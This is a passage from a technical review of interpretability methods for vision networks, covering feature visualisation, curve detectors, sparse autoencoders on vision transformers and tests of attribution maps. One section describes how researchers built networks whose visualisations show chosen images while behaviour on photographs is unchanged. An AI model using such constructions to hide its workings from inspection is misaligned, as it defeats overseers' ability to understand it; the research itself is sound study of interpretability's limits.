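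Without a regulariser, the result tends to look like noise even though it excites the unit strongly. One common regulariser penalises the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. Another shifts or rotates the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after small movements remain. These choices make the pictures legible but also partly determine what they show. A strong smoothness penalty, for instance, would remove fine texture even if the unit responds to it.

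Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) argue in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that the method establishes a causal link, because pixels change from the initial noise only in ways that make the unit respond more. The link holds for the synthetic image, but the same pattern may not excite the unit in photographs, and other patterns may also excite it. To look for other patterns, researchers optimise several images at once and add a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them.

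### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined unit 379 and nine other units in layer 3b over several months. Feature visualisation produced curves for all ten, even with a diversity term. Unit 379 could still have a second, weaker preference that would not appear in an image built to excite it as strongly as possible, so Cammarata also looked at its weaker responses. Without seeing the unit's activations, he sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at least 45 degrees off the preferred orientation, and unrelated images.

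When unit 379 responded strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that produced weak responses were labeled "unrelated". To weigh strong responses against weak ones, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation value by its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation.

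They attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. As evidence, they visualised the part of each image's layer 3a activity that drove the unit, and subtle curves appeared in many images labelled "unrelated". This test may be partly circular, because it multiplies the layer 3a activations by the weights connecting them to unit 379, and weights that detect curves may well produce a curve-like picture from weak or scattered input.

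Drawings gave cleaner evidence because they show curves without the clocks and other content that accompany them in photographs. Simple drawn curves excited the unit by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The response depended on orientation, tolerated a wide range of radii and hardly changed with colour or brightness. Drawn angles excited the unit most when they came closest to the preferred curve, and rounding them off increased the response. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations, so the unit is less robust than its average behaviour suggests.

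When Cammarata and colleagues rotated natural images, each unit's response peaked around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, another's began. The ten units left two large gaps in the range of orientations, but units that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill these gaps.

InceptionV1 has curve-related units in four consecutive layers:

| Layer | Behaviour of the curve units |
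|---|---|
| conv2d2 (third convolutional layer) | Respond to several small nested curves, or to a line with short perpendicular lines; weak second response to the opposite orientation |
| 3a | Respond to single curves; weak second response remains |
| 3b | Respond to curves in one range of orientations, with no second response |
| 4a | Look like curve detectors, but some respond to particular objects |

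A unit in layer 4a appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues consider it a judgement call whether to describe a unit at this depth as detecting curves or cups. Testing the unit with drawn curves can't show which description is right, because the tilted rim of a cup is a curve.

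Activations alone do not show how the network computes a curve. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed finding the algorithm by studying the weights that connect units. The claim that later features are composed of recognisable earlier ones needs this kind of evidence. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, provided it for the curve detectors. They found an algorithm in the weights that combines lines and edges into curves, and used its core ideas to set the weights of a new network by hand. The new network's curve units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm is therefore sufficient to produce approximately this behaviour.

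### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen units in layer 3a of InceptionV1 respond to high-low frequency boundaries, where fine detail meets a smooth or blurry area. Konz and colleagues trained probes for these boundaries, which are a less obvious feature than the edges and curves that researchers expected to find. Many of the photographs that excite the units most strongly show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a microphone's latticework or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show watermark text or the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, so the units can respond without an object boundary.

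Schubert and colleagues confirmed the preference with synthetic images in which they varied the orientation of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

The weights show how the network builds them. Let $W_{x,y,c}$ be the weight from channel $c$ of an earlier layer, at position $(x,y)$, to one of these units. Schubert and colleagues approximated the weights with two parts:

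$$W_{x,y,c} \approx S^{(1)}_{x,y}F^{(1)}_c + S^{(2)}_{x,y}F^{(2)}_c, \qquad F^{(1)}_c, F^{(2)}_c \ge 0$$

Each $F$ lists how much every channel contributes, and each $S$ maps where that contribution excites or inhibits the unit. One list contained channels that respond to fine patterns and the other contained channels that respond to coarse ones, largely regardless of orientation. The two maps were close to mirror images. For example, fine patterns excite a vertical detector on the left and inhibit it on the right, while coarse patterns do the opposite. The same two lists worked for all fifteen units, which differ mainly in their maps.

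Schubert and colleagues recovered similar lists in networks without the narrow layer that InceptionV1 has between conv2d2 and 3a. That layer could have favoured the result in InceptionV1, because it forces the connections through a small number of channels. In the next layer, 3b, the detectors contribute mostly to units for object boundaries. Of the 20 units in 3b with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight take part in boundary detection.

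This is good evidence that features are composed over a few layers, from frequency to frequency contrast to object boundary. Schubert and colleagues found such detectors at 29% to 33% depth in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, as well as in InceptionV1. The agreement in depth is less precise than it looks, because 29% in AlexNet is the second convolutional layer, and moving one layer up or down would change the figure by about 14 points.

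### Tests with people

If a picture explains what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. On each trial, participants saw some reference images that excited one unit strongly and some that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The references were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images made with a method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017.

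| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | Strongest and weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 participants | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | One strongest | about 65% | 73% |

Without references, participants in the first experiment did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and on average 3.7 seconds faster. Experts and lay people performed equally well. Borowski and colleagues also compared random units with units selected as easy to interpret, most of which came from the 2017 publication by Olah and colleagues. Results were only slightly better for the selected units, and the difference was not significant, which suggests that published visualisations are reasonably representative in this respect.

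Accuracy was fairly high in most layers, and photographs were better references than synthetic images in most of them. Synthetic images therefore had no clear general advantage at any depth, even though the visualisations changed from stripes, colours and textures in lower layers to objects and their parts in higher ones.

Two features of the design affect how to interpret the percentages. Borowski and colleagues deliberately took the new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range to estimate the best possible performance, which makes the task easier than predicting responses to typical images. Participants can also choose correctly by matching photographs that look alike. Someone who sees nine clocks as references for unit 379 will pick the new photograph with a clock in it and probably be right, without learning that the unit responds to curves. Photographs may therefore be better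 for predicting a unit's strongest responses, and drawings may be better for identifying the property that causes them.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, cite this experiment and later ones by Zimmermann and colleagues as evidence that people often struggle to understand feature visualisations. In their own study, they asked whether a perfectly clear visualisation could still misrepresent the unit.

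### Visualisations that misrepresent a unit

Geirhos and colleagues first built networks to deceive the method. Suppose $F$ is a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ one that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualisation. With a large constant $k$, the circuit works as follows:

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max\big(0,\, F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C$$

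For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and the new unit $A$ responds to feathers. During visualisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and the optimisation produces a doughnut. Replacing every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way allowed the visualisations to show any chosen image, including the Mona Lisa, and reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues modified a layer of ResNet-50 by adding components that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs produce. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

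Nobody has a reason to build such circuits into an ordinary research network, so the more important question is whether untampered networks also process the two kinds of image differently. Geirhos and colleagues compared photographs of a category with the visualisation of the last-layer unit for the same category. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two images' activations at some layer, their score is in effect

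$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{photo, visualisation}} - \rho_{\text{different categories}}}{\rho_{\text{same category}} - \rho_{\text{different categories}}}$$

A score of 1 means a cat photograph resembles the cat visualisation as much as it resembles another cat photograph, and a score of 0 means it resembles the visualisation no more than a cat resembles an aeroplane. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1 and rose only in the last third.

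This is a mild criticism for early layers, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may have different low-level features from a photograph. Two cat photographs may also share few edges, which would make the denominator small and the score unreliable. The low score in middle layers matters more, because those layers respond to object parts that a cat visualisation should contain. But the test covers only visualisations of last-layer units, so it doesn't apply to the curve detectors, whose visualisations agreed with their responses to photographs and drawings.

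Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the locations and values of a function's maximum and minimum guarantee almost nothing about the rest of the function. For example, suppose two units take the same two input pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The first unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the second computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both have their maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$, so their visualisations are identical. But for the image $(1,0)$, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

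Fixing the image's total contrast, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, would help in this example, because the two maxima would then be at about $(0.99, 0.11)$ and $(0.11, 0.99)$, in proportion to the weights. First-layer filters are linear before the cut-off at zero, so this kind of visualisation could describe them completely, although displaying the weights is easier. Deeper units are not linear, and no such constraint removes the general problem. However, the proof shows only that a misleading unit with the same visualisation can always exist, not that training produces one. The 82% accuracy of Borowski's participants suggests that many trained units are less misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside photographs.

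### Units that respond to unrelated things

A *polysemantic* unit responds strongly to several unrelated things, so even a complete list of the images that excite it may have no simple description. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network can represent more features than it has units, as long as only a few of them are present at once. For example, suppose a layer has two units, and an apple produces the activations (1, 0), a clock (0, 1) and a dog (0.71, 0.71). Each object has its own direction, but the first unit responds to both apples and dogs.

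A *sparse autoencoder* tries to find these directions. It is a model that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set, often called a *dictionary*. In the TopK version, an activation vector $x$ with $d$ values becomes a vector $z$ with $f$ values, where $f$ is usually larger than $d$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

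TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, usually with an extra term that reduces the number of unused features.

In the example, suppose the autoencoder has three features with the directions for apple, clock and dog, its encoder uses the same directions, and $k = 1$. A dog's activations score 0.71 for apple, 0.71 for clock and about 1 for dog, so the autoencoder correctly keeps only the dog feature. But if a photograph shows an apple beside a clock and their activations add up to (1, 1), the dog feature again has the highest score, about 1.4. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations almost exactly using only the dog feature, although the photograph contains no dog. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the features are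 the right ones.

Liv Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and tested the resulting features on the same kinds of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features responded to curves at orientations in the gaps between those of the known curve detectors. The drawings provided an independent check because nobody had chosen them to suit the new features. The result suggests that InceptionV1 detects these curves with combinations of units that an inspection of single units would miss.

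### 6,600 features in three vision transformers

Transformer units tend to be more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks, and optimised images of them are harder to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore relies on sparse autoencoders and photographs. The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer they studied in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, which have 12 blocks each.

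They first compared features with individual values of the residual stream, which they call neurons. For each layer, they rated a mix of 640 feature and neuron displays as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or uninterpretable (0), without knowing which kind each was. Sixteen students with no specialist knowledge did the same. Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons at every layer. Scores were generally higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where features often corresponded to things that are hard to name, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. Borowski's participants had no comparable difficulty with the middle layers of InceptionV1, but they only had to match pictures, not say what the pictures had in common.

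The researchers then assigned 6,600 features (200 from each of 11 layers in three models) to categories such as colour, line, texture and object. Features for colours and lines were most common in early layers, and features for objects and other meaningful content became more common in later layers. The pattern was similar in CLIP, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT.

Early features could be interpreted only within single patches. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners that fit inside a single patch, but not to corners that straddle two. A curve detector in a convolutional network doesn't have this limitation, because its filters slide across the image in small steps. By layer 5, one feature responds to the foreheads of very different animals.

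To look for curve detectors, the researchers drew curves of many angles and curvatures inside the patches. They found features in the ViT's second layer that each respond to one range of angles and that together cover the full circle. They also looked for *position detectors*, which respond to a place in the image whatever it contains. If $r_p$ is the proportion of images in which a feature is active at patch $p$, and $r$ is the average over all $T$ patches, the measure is

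$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

The mutual information between a feature's activity and patch position is zero if the feature is equally active everywhere. With 14 rows of patches, a feature that is active throughout one row and nowhere else scores 0.26 (using natural logarithms), well above the study's threshold of 0.05. Position detectors mark particular rows, columns or small areas in early layers and become more diffuse in later layers. This supports the suspicion that a probe for distance or scene layout can use patch position.

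### Circuits of features

A list of features at each layer doesn't establish that later ones depend on earlier ones. The *residual replacement model* connects them. It represents the residual stream at each layer by its sparse features, plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and estimates how much each feature $u$ affects the output through a feature $v$ in the next layer:

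$$I(u \to v) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the score of the target category relative to the average score, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The method builds a *circuit* by starting from the most important features in the last layer and working backwards, keeping the $k$ most important ones at each layer.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, a circuit with three features per layer represented green colour in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6 and round fruits in layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smith apples appeared in layer 9 and remained through the last layer. Another circuit progressed from colour contrast to a line detector, then a curve detector and then a more complex one, much like the sequence in InceptionV1.

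The measure of a circuit's quality is *faithfulness*, the share of the category's score that remains when only the circuit is intact and the other features are set to their medians:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

The researchers computed this for 1,500 ImageNet photographs and summarised it over circuits of increasing size, as the area under the curve:

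| Model | Random neurons | Neuron circuit | Random features | Feature circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 24.9% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 24.7% | 42.8% | 27.5% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 25.0% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 82.3% |

Features clearly do better than neurons in all three models. The 94.1% covers sizes from an empty circuit to the full model, so it doesn't mean that three features per layer reproduce 94% of the score for the apple. The figure also depends on a correction for the noisy gradients of transformers, without which it was 74.2% for ViT. Features may also have an advantage unrelated to their meaning, because the error term counts as a single node even though it can contain everything the autoencoder missed, and neuron circuits have no equivalent. In the Granny Smith circuit, the researchers found that error terms seemed to play a significant role between layers 0 and 1 and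 between layers 8 and 9, the second of which is where the feature for the apple itself emerges.

The evidence that features in the apple circuit combine to form new ones is also weaker than it appears in the diagram. The researchers infer that two layer 3 features jointly build a layer 4 feature because their cosine similarities with it are 0.44 and 0.48, while their sum has a similarity of 0.62. But adding any two nearly perpendicular vectors with those similarities would give about the same value, and a single layer 3 feature reaches 0.68 on its own. Whether two lines form a curve depends on where they are, but the model averages each feature over all patches, so its circuits omit the spatial arrangement that can be seen in the weights of InceptionV1.

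An experiment on misleading cues avoids most of these problems, because it measures the network's own output. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph included a graffiti feature. The researchers deleted one feature of this kind for each of seven categories and measured how well the ViT's scores separated images of the real object from images containing only the cue. Separation improved from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and overall accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). The network was therefore using these late features. Nobody has yet done the same for the colour and line features in the early layers of the circuits.

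### How much depends on the dictionary and the display

The researchers chose autoencoders whose error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 / \|x\|^2$, was below 0.15. The denominator includes any component shared by all activation vectors, which the offset $b$ can reproduce without using any features, so the features may explain less than 85% of the variation between vectors. If half of the squared length were common to all vectors, an error of 0.15 would be 30% of that variation. The role of the error terms in the apple circuit suggests that the missing part is not necessarily noise.

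Deeper layers, except for the last two, generally needed more features, or more of them active at once, to reach the same error. A comparison across layers can therefore hold either the error or the dictionary size constant, but not both. Dictionary size also affects how specific the features are. A small dictionary may have one feature for round fruit where a larger one has separate features for apples and oranges, so a count of general and specific features at each layer partly reflects the size the researchers chose.

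Chance matters too, because training starts from random weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. In the same year, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a variant, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, to make the dictionaries of large vision models more stable. A simple way to measure stability is to train two dictionaries from different starting points and compare the directions of their features, $w_i$ and $w'_j$, scaled to length one:

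$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{f}\sum_{i=1}^{f} \max_j\; w_i \cdot w'_j$$

A value of 1 means that every feature has an exact counterpart. For 3,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for each would average about 0.12. The 6,600 labels come from one dictionary for each layer and model, so a particular feature, such as the one for foreheads, might not reappear in another dictionary. The proportions of colour, line and object features could be more stable than the features themselves, but testing this would require labelling several dictionaries.

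The labels may also exaggerate the progression from low to high levels. Annotators saw the patches and whole images that excited each feature most, along with the associated ImageNet categories. The researchers added the patches because early features often respond to only one or a few of them, which makes the whole image uninformative. They describe the category information as especially useful for late features. Similarly, a feature counts as "line" or "shape" if the structure appears within a patch, and as "semantic" if a concept recurs across images. If an early feature responds to blue patches that are mostly sky, an annotator could label it "colour" from the patches or "object" from the images, and knowing the layer could influence the choice. The researchers cross-checked their labels, but this wouldn't remove a bias that the annotators shared.

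In a stricter test, features from all layers would be shuffled and shown without layer numbers or category names. One group of annotators would label them from patches alone and another from whole images. If the progression appeared in both groups, the difference in display could not have caused it. Repeating the procedure on an untrained ViT would show how much of the progression comes from the architecture. The evidence for curve detectors depends much less on choices about display and labelling, because the researchers could measure the detectors' responses to drawn curves without asking annotators to interpret them.

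## Attribution maps computed at different layers

An *attribution map* scores how much each region of an image contributed to one chosen output, such as a classifier's score for "apple". It describes what that output depended on for that image, while probes and sparse features describe what a layer's activations contain. Suppose a layer has two values at each position, redness $r$ and smoothness $s$, and the rest of the network computes the apple score as $2r + 0s$. A probe can read smoothness perfectly from this layer, but smoothness has zero attribution because it contributes nothing to the score.

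The map wouldn't show that redness was responsible either, because researchers usually add up the channels at each position before displaying it. A bright patch over the apple means that something there raised the score, but it could have been the apple's colour, outline or texture.

### Three ways to compute a map

*Backpropagation-based* methods use the gradient of the score $F$, which measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. *Input times gradient* multiplies this gradient by the pixel's value:

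$$A(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}$$

In a network that consists only of weighted sums and cut-offs at zero, these products add up exactly to the score, apart from the contribution of the constant offsets. But a gradient covers only tiny changes. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, then stays at 1. For a pixel with brightness 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the attribution, although blacking out the pixel would reduce the score from 1 to 0. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one:

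$$A(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the score.

*Activation-based* methods add up a layer's own maps. The best-known of them, Grad-CAM, weights the map $A^k$ of each channel $k$ by its average gradient over all $Z$ positions and removes negative values:

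$$A_{\text{CAM}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}$$

*Perturbation-based* methods change the input and measure the effect. *Occlusion* covers a small square of the image, records how far the score falls, and repeats this at every position.

Researchers normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and the other methods to the pixels, but all of them can start at any layer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, split the network in two and treat the activations at the split as if they were the image. Input times gradient then multiplies each activation by its own gradient, and occlusion covers squares of the activation maps. The result has the resolution of the chosen layer, and they enlarge it to the size of the image. For the 448-pixel images in their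 tests, the maps of the classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18 have these sizes:

| Starting layer | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 448 × 448 | 448 × 448 |
| Middle | 56 × 56 | 56 × 56 |
| Final convolutional layer | 28 × 28 | 14 × 14 |

Each value in VGG11's final map covers a square 16 pixels wide once the map is enlarged to the size of the input image. The value can depend on a square 134 pixels wide, according to the receptive-field formula, so the enlarged map looks more precise than it is. A map from this layer also explains only the few fully connected layers that follow it and leaves out the eight convolutional layers before it.

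### Grids in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph. The *grid pointing game* (GridPG), which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021, gets around this by joining photographs of different categories into one image. Attributions for the apple score should then fall on the apple photograph. If $P_i$ is the total positive attribution that falls on photograph $i$, the localisation score of that photograph in a grid of $m$ photographs is

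$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_m}$$

For example, a map for "apple" might have these totals of positive attribution:

| | |
|---|---|
| Apple: 12 | Clock: 3 |
| Dog: 4 | Car: 1 |

The score is 12/20 = 0.6. An even spread would give 0.25 and a perfect map would give 1. Negative attributions do not affect the score.

Rao and colleagues built 500 such grids from photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They tested every photograph in each grid, which gave 2,000 maps per method. A correct map can still get a low GridPG score. In one grid, two photographs showed different kinds of dog, and occlusion assigned attribution to both when explaining the score for one of them. This was correct, because the network responded to features that the dogs share.

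Rao, Böhle and Schiele designed two stricter tests. In *DiFull*, the network processes each photograph in the grid separately, and each photograph has its own classification head. Nothing outside a photograph can affect its score, so any attribution there is wrong. Covering the other photographs would not guarantee this. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out that the shape and position of the cover can still influence the network. *DiPart* is closer to normal use. It keeps the separate heads, but the network processes the whole grid at once, so a head can also receive information from a neighbouring photograph where receptive fields cross the border. In both tests, the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same category, so a method that highlights everything typical of that category, whether or not the network used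 it, will mark both.

### Results by method and layer

The pattern was similar in VGG11 and ResNet18, and scores on DiPart were close to those on DiFull:

| Method | GridPG from the input | GridPG from the final layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Close to an even spread | Very good | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Very good | Poor |
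| Occlusion | Good for about half the images | Better than from the input | Nearly perfect, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE (covers random sets of regions) | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM fails the DiFull test because it averages gradients over positions. Suppose a 2 × 2 grid has photographs of apples at the top left and bottom right, and one channel of the final layer has the value 5 at those two positions and 0 at the other two. Only the top-left photograph can affect the class score, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to ¼ and multiplies the whole channel by that average, which gives each apple 1.25 and a localisation score of 0.5. Input times gradient gives the top-left apple 5 × 1 = 5 and the other 5 × 0 = 0, for a localisation score of 1.

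Gradient methods get near-perfect scores on DiFull because the test disconnects regions of the input, and the gradient of a disconnected region is always zero. A good method must pass, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that passing isn't sufficient. DiFull can't show whether the attributions inside the correct photograph are right.

The 2023 study extended the tests to seven convolutional networks and to every depth. Input times gradient and integrated gradients improved steadily towards the final layer, while Grad-CAM performed poorly except near the end of the network. Only *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) scored highly at every depth. LRP distributes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed to the next layer.

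This result depends heavily on the setting $\gamma$, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. At values up to 0.01, LRP localised poorly, particularly when attributions were computed at the input. At larger values, LRP largely preserves the signs of the attributions at the final layer, where localisation is easy, and carries them back to the pixels. Its high localisation score at the input may therefore mainly reflect what happens at the end of the network.

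The version of LRP that scored best can also fail DiFull. Rao and colleagues added two units to a network, one that passes on the total activation $R$ of the disconnected photographs and one that passes on $-R$. These cancel, so the network's output doesn't change. But this version of LRP distributes credit only among positive contributions. If the correct photograph contributes 2 and $R$ is 98, the disconnected photographs receive 98% of the credit for a score they can't affect.

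### How depth confounded the rankings

Earlier comparisons applied Grad-CAM at the final layer and gradient methods at the input, so they compared layers as well as methods. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods at the final layer, integrated gradients and input times gradient, which researchers had often criticised as noisy, localised about as well as Grad-CAM.

Blurring the maps computed at the input also removed much of their remaining difference from those at the final layer. The rank correlation between localisation scores shows how far integrated gradients, computed at the pixels and then blurred, succeeded and failed on the same grids as Grad-CAM at the final layer. In VGG11, a blur 129 pixels wide raised this correlation from 0.34 to 0.80, and with a blur 257 pixels wide, integrated gradients localised better than Grad-CAM. In ResNet18, the correlation rose from 0.18 to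 0.63. Blurring removes most of the fine detail that is the reason for starting at the pixels, and it lets some attribution leak into neighbouring photographs.

Blurring did not help input times gradient in ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was *batch normalisation*, a step that centres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of their contributions. Blurring helped in VGG11, which does not have this step, but not when they tested a version with it.

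Maps from late layers single out objects better than maps from early layers, but given these results, the improvement is weak evidence of which features each layer encodes. It therefore does little to support a feature hierarchy in which objects are represented late. A map from a late layer is coarser and covers fewer layers of the network's computation, and on VGG11 a blurred map from the pixels can localise objects just as well.

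### Randomising the weights

A map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test that replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the originals. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network, stayed largely the same. This suggests that guided backpropagation maps mostly trace edges in the image.

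Later work questioned how much such a test can establish. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of images can produce the result, because the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight an object if it is the only structure in the picture. Alexander Binder and colleagues raised two further objections in 2023. First, meaningless noise passes easily, since two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Units with strong activations are then still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so a correct map should change only in part. A map that doesn't change at all is therefore a warning sign, but the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods. DiFull avoids these objections because it compares a map with regions known to be irrelevant, not with another map.

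### The same backbone with a different probe

Researchers also compute maps for the predictions of a linear probe on a frozen network, or *backbone*. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found that the maps depend strongly on the loss used to train that probe. They compared the usual cross-entropy with *binary cross-entropy*, which treats every category as a separate yes-or-no question. With LRP maps on ResNet-50 backbones, the GridPG scores were:

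| Training of the frozen backbone | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 (without labels) | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL (without labels) | 48% | 66% |
| DINO (without labels) | 52% | 92% |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 19% | 51% |

The likely reason is that cross-entropy leaves the probe's weights partly undetermined. It uses only the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if every category's score changes by the same amount. Adding one vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of all categories has exactly this effect:

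$$\frac{\exp\big((w_c + \Delta w)^\top a\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((w_k + \Delta w)^\top a\big)} = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top a)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top a)}$$

where $a$ is the vector of frozen activations. Suppose an image contains an apple, which produces an activation of 3, and a clock, which produces an activation of 2. Adding $\Delta w = (-1, 1)$ to a sensible probe gives:

| Probe | Category | Weights | Contribution of apple region | Contribution of clock region | Score |
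|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Apple | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Original | Clock | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shifted | Apple | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shifted | Clock | (−1, 2) | −3 | 4 | 1 |

Both probes give "apple" a probability of 73% against "clock", but the original probe attributes the apple score entirely to the apple, and the shifted probe entirely to the clock. Gairola and colleagues constructed two equivalent probes for a real network, and their GridPG scores for one grid were 65.7% and 11.9%.

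Binary cross-entropy does distinguish such probes. For a photograph of only a clock, the shifted probe raises the "apple" score from 0 to 2 and the "clock" score by 2 as well. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't change because both scores rise equally, but binary cross-entropy increases from about 0.8 to 2.1. Another remedy would be to explain the difference between two scores. In the table, the contributions to the apple score minus the clock score are 3 and −2 under both probes.

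The effect does not appear in every method or test. On ordinary backbones, input times gradient and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently. For vision transformers, a method that combines attention with gradients gained 4.4 to 15.7 points on GridPG, while accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Tests on single photographs score the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's bounding box. On these, the scores of three transformer methods changed by −0.7 to +2.3 points. The loss seems to matter most when an image contains objects of several categories.

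The mechanism does not easily explain why GridPG scores also rose by up to 4.8 points for *attention rollout*, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. The frozen backbone computes those weights, so changing the probe should not change a standard rollout map. Some other difference, perhaps in the choice of test images, may have contributed to the reported gains.

A map of a probe's prediction thus depends on both the backbone and the probe. Even if the map spreads across the background, the layer may represent the object clearly and the probe may classify it correctly. The probe's complexity also affects the map. With integrated gradients on the DINO backbone, replacing the linear probe with a three-layer one designed to be interpretable raised the GridPG score from 70% to 89%. Ordinary multi-layer probes, however, lowered scores on the ImageNet grids.

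### Noisy gradients in transformers

Gradient maps of vision transformers tend to be noisy and to show the grid of patches. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of the noise to the way a transformer's layers depend on their input. A layer such as attention multiplies its input $X$ by weights that it has itself computed from $X$. Leaving out constant offsets, $F(X) = L(X)\,X$, and the product rule gives the derivative two parts:

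$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

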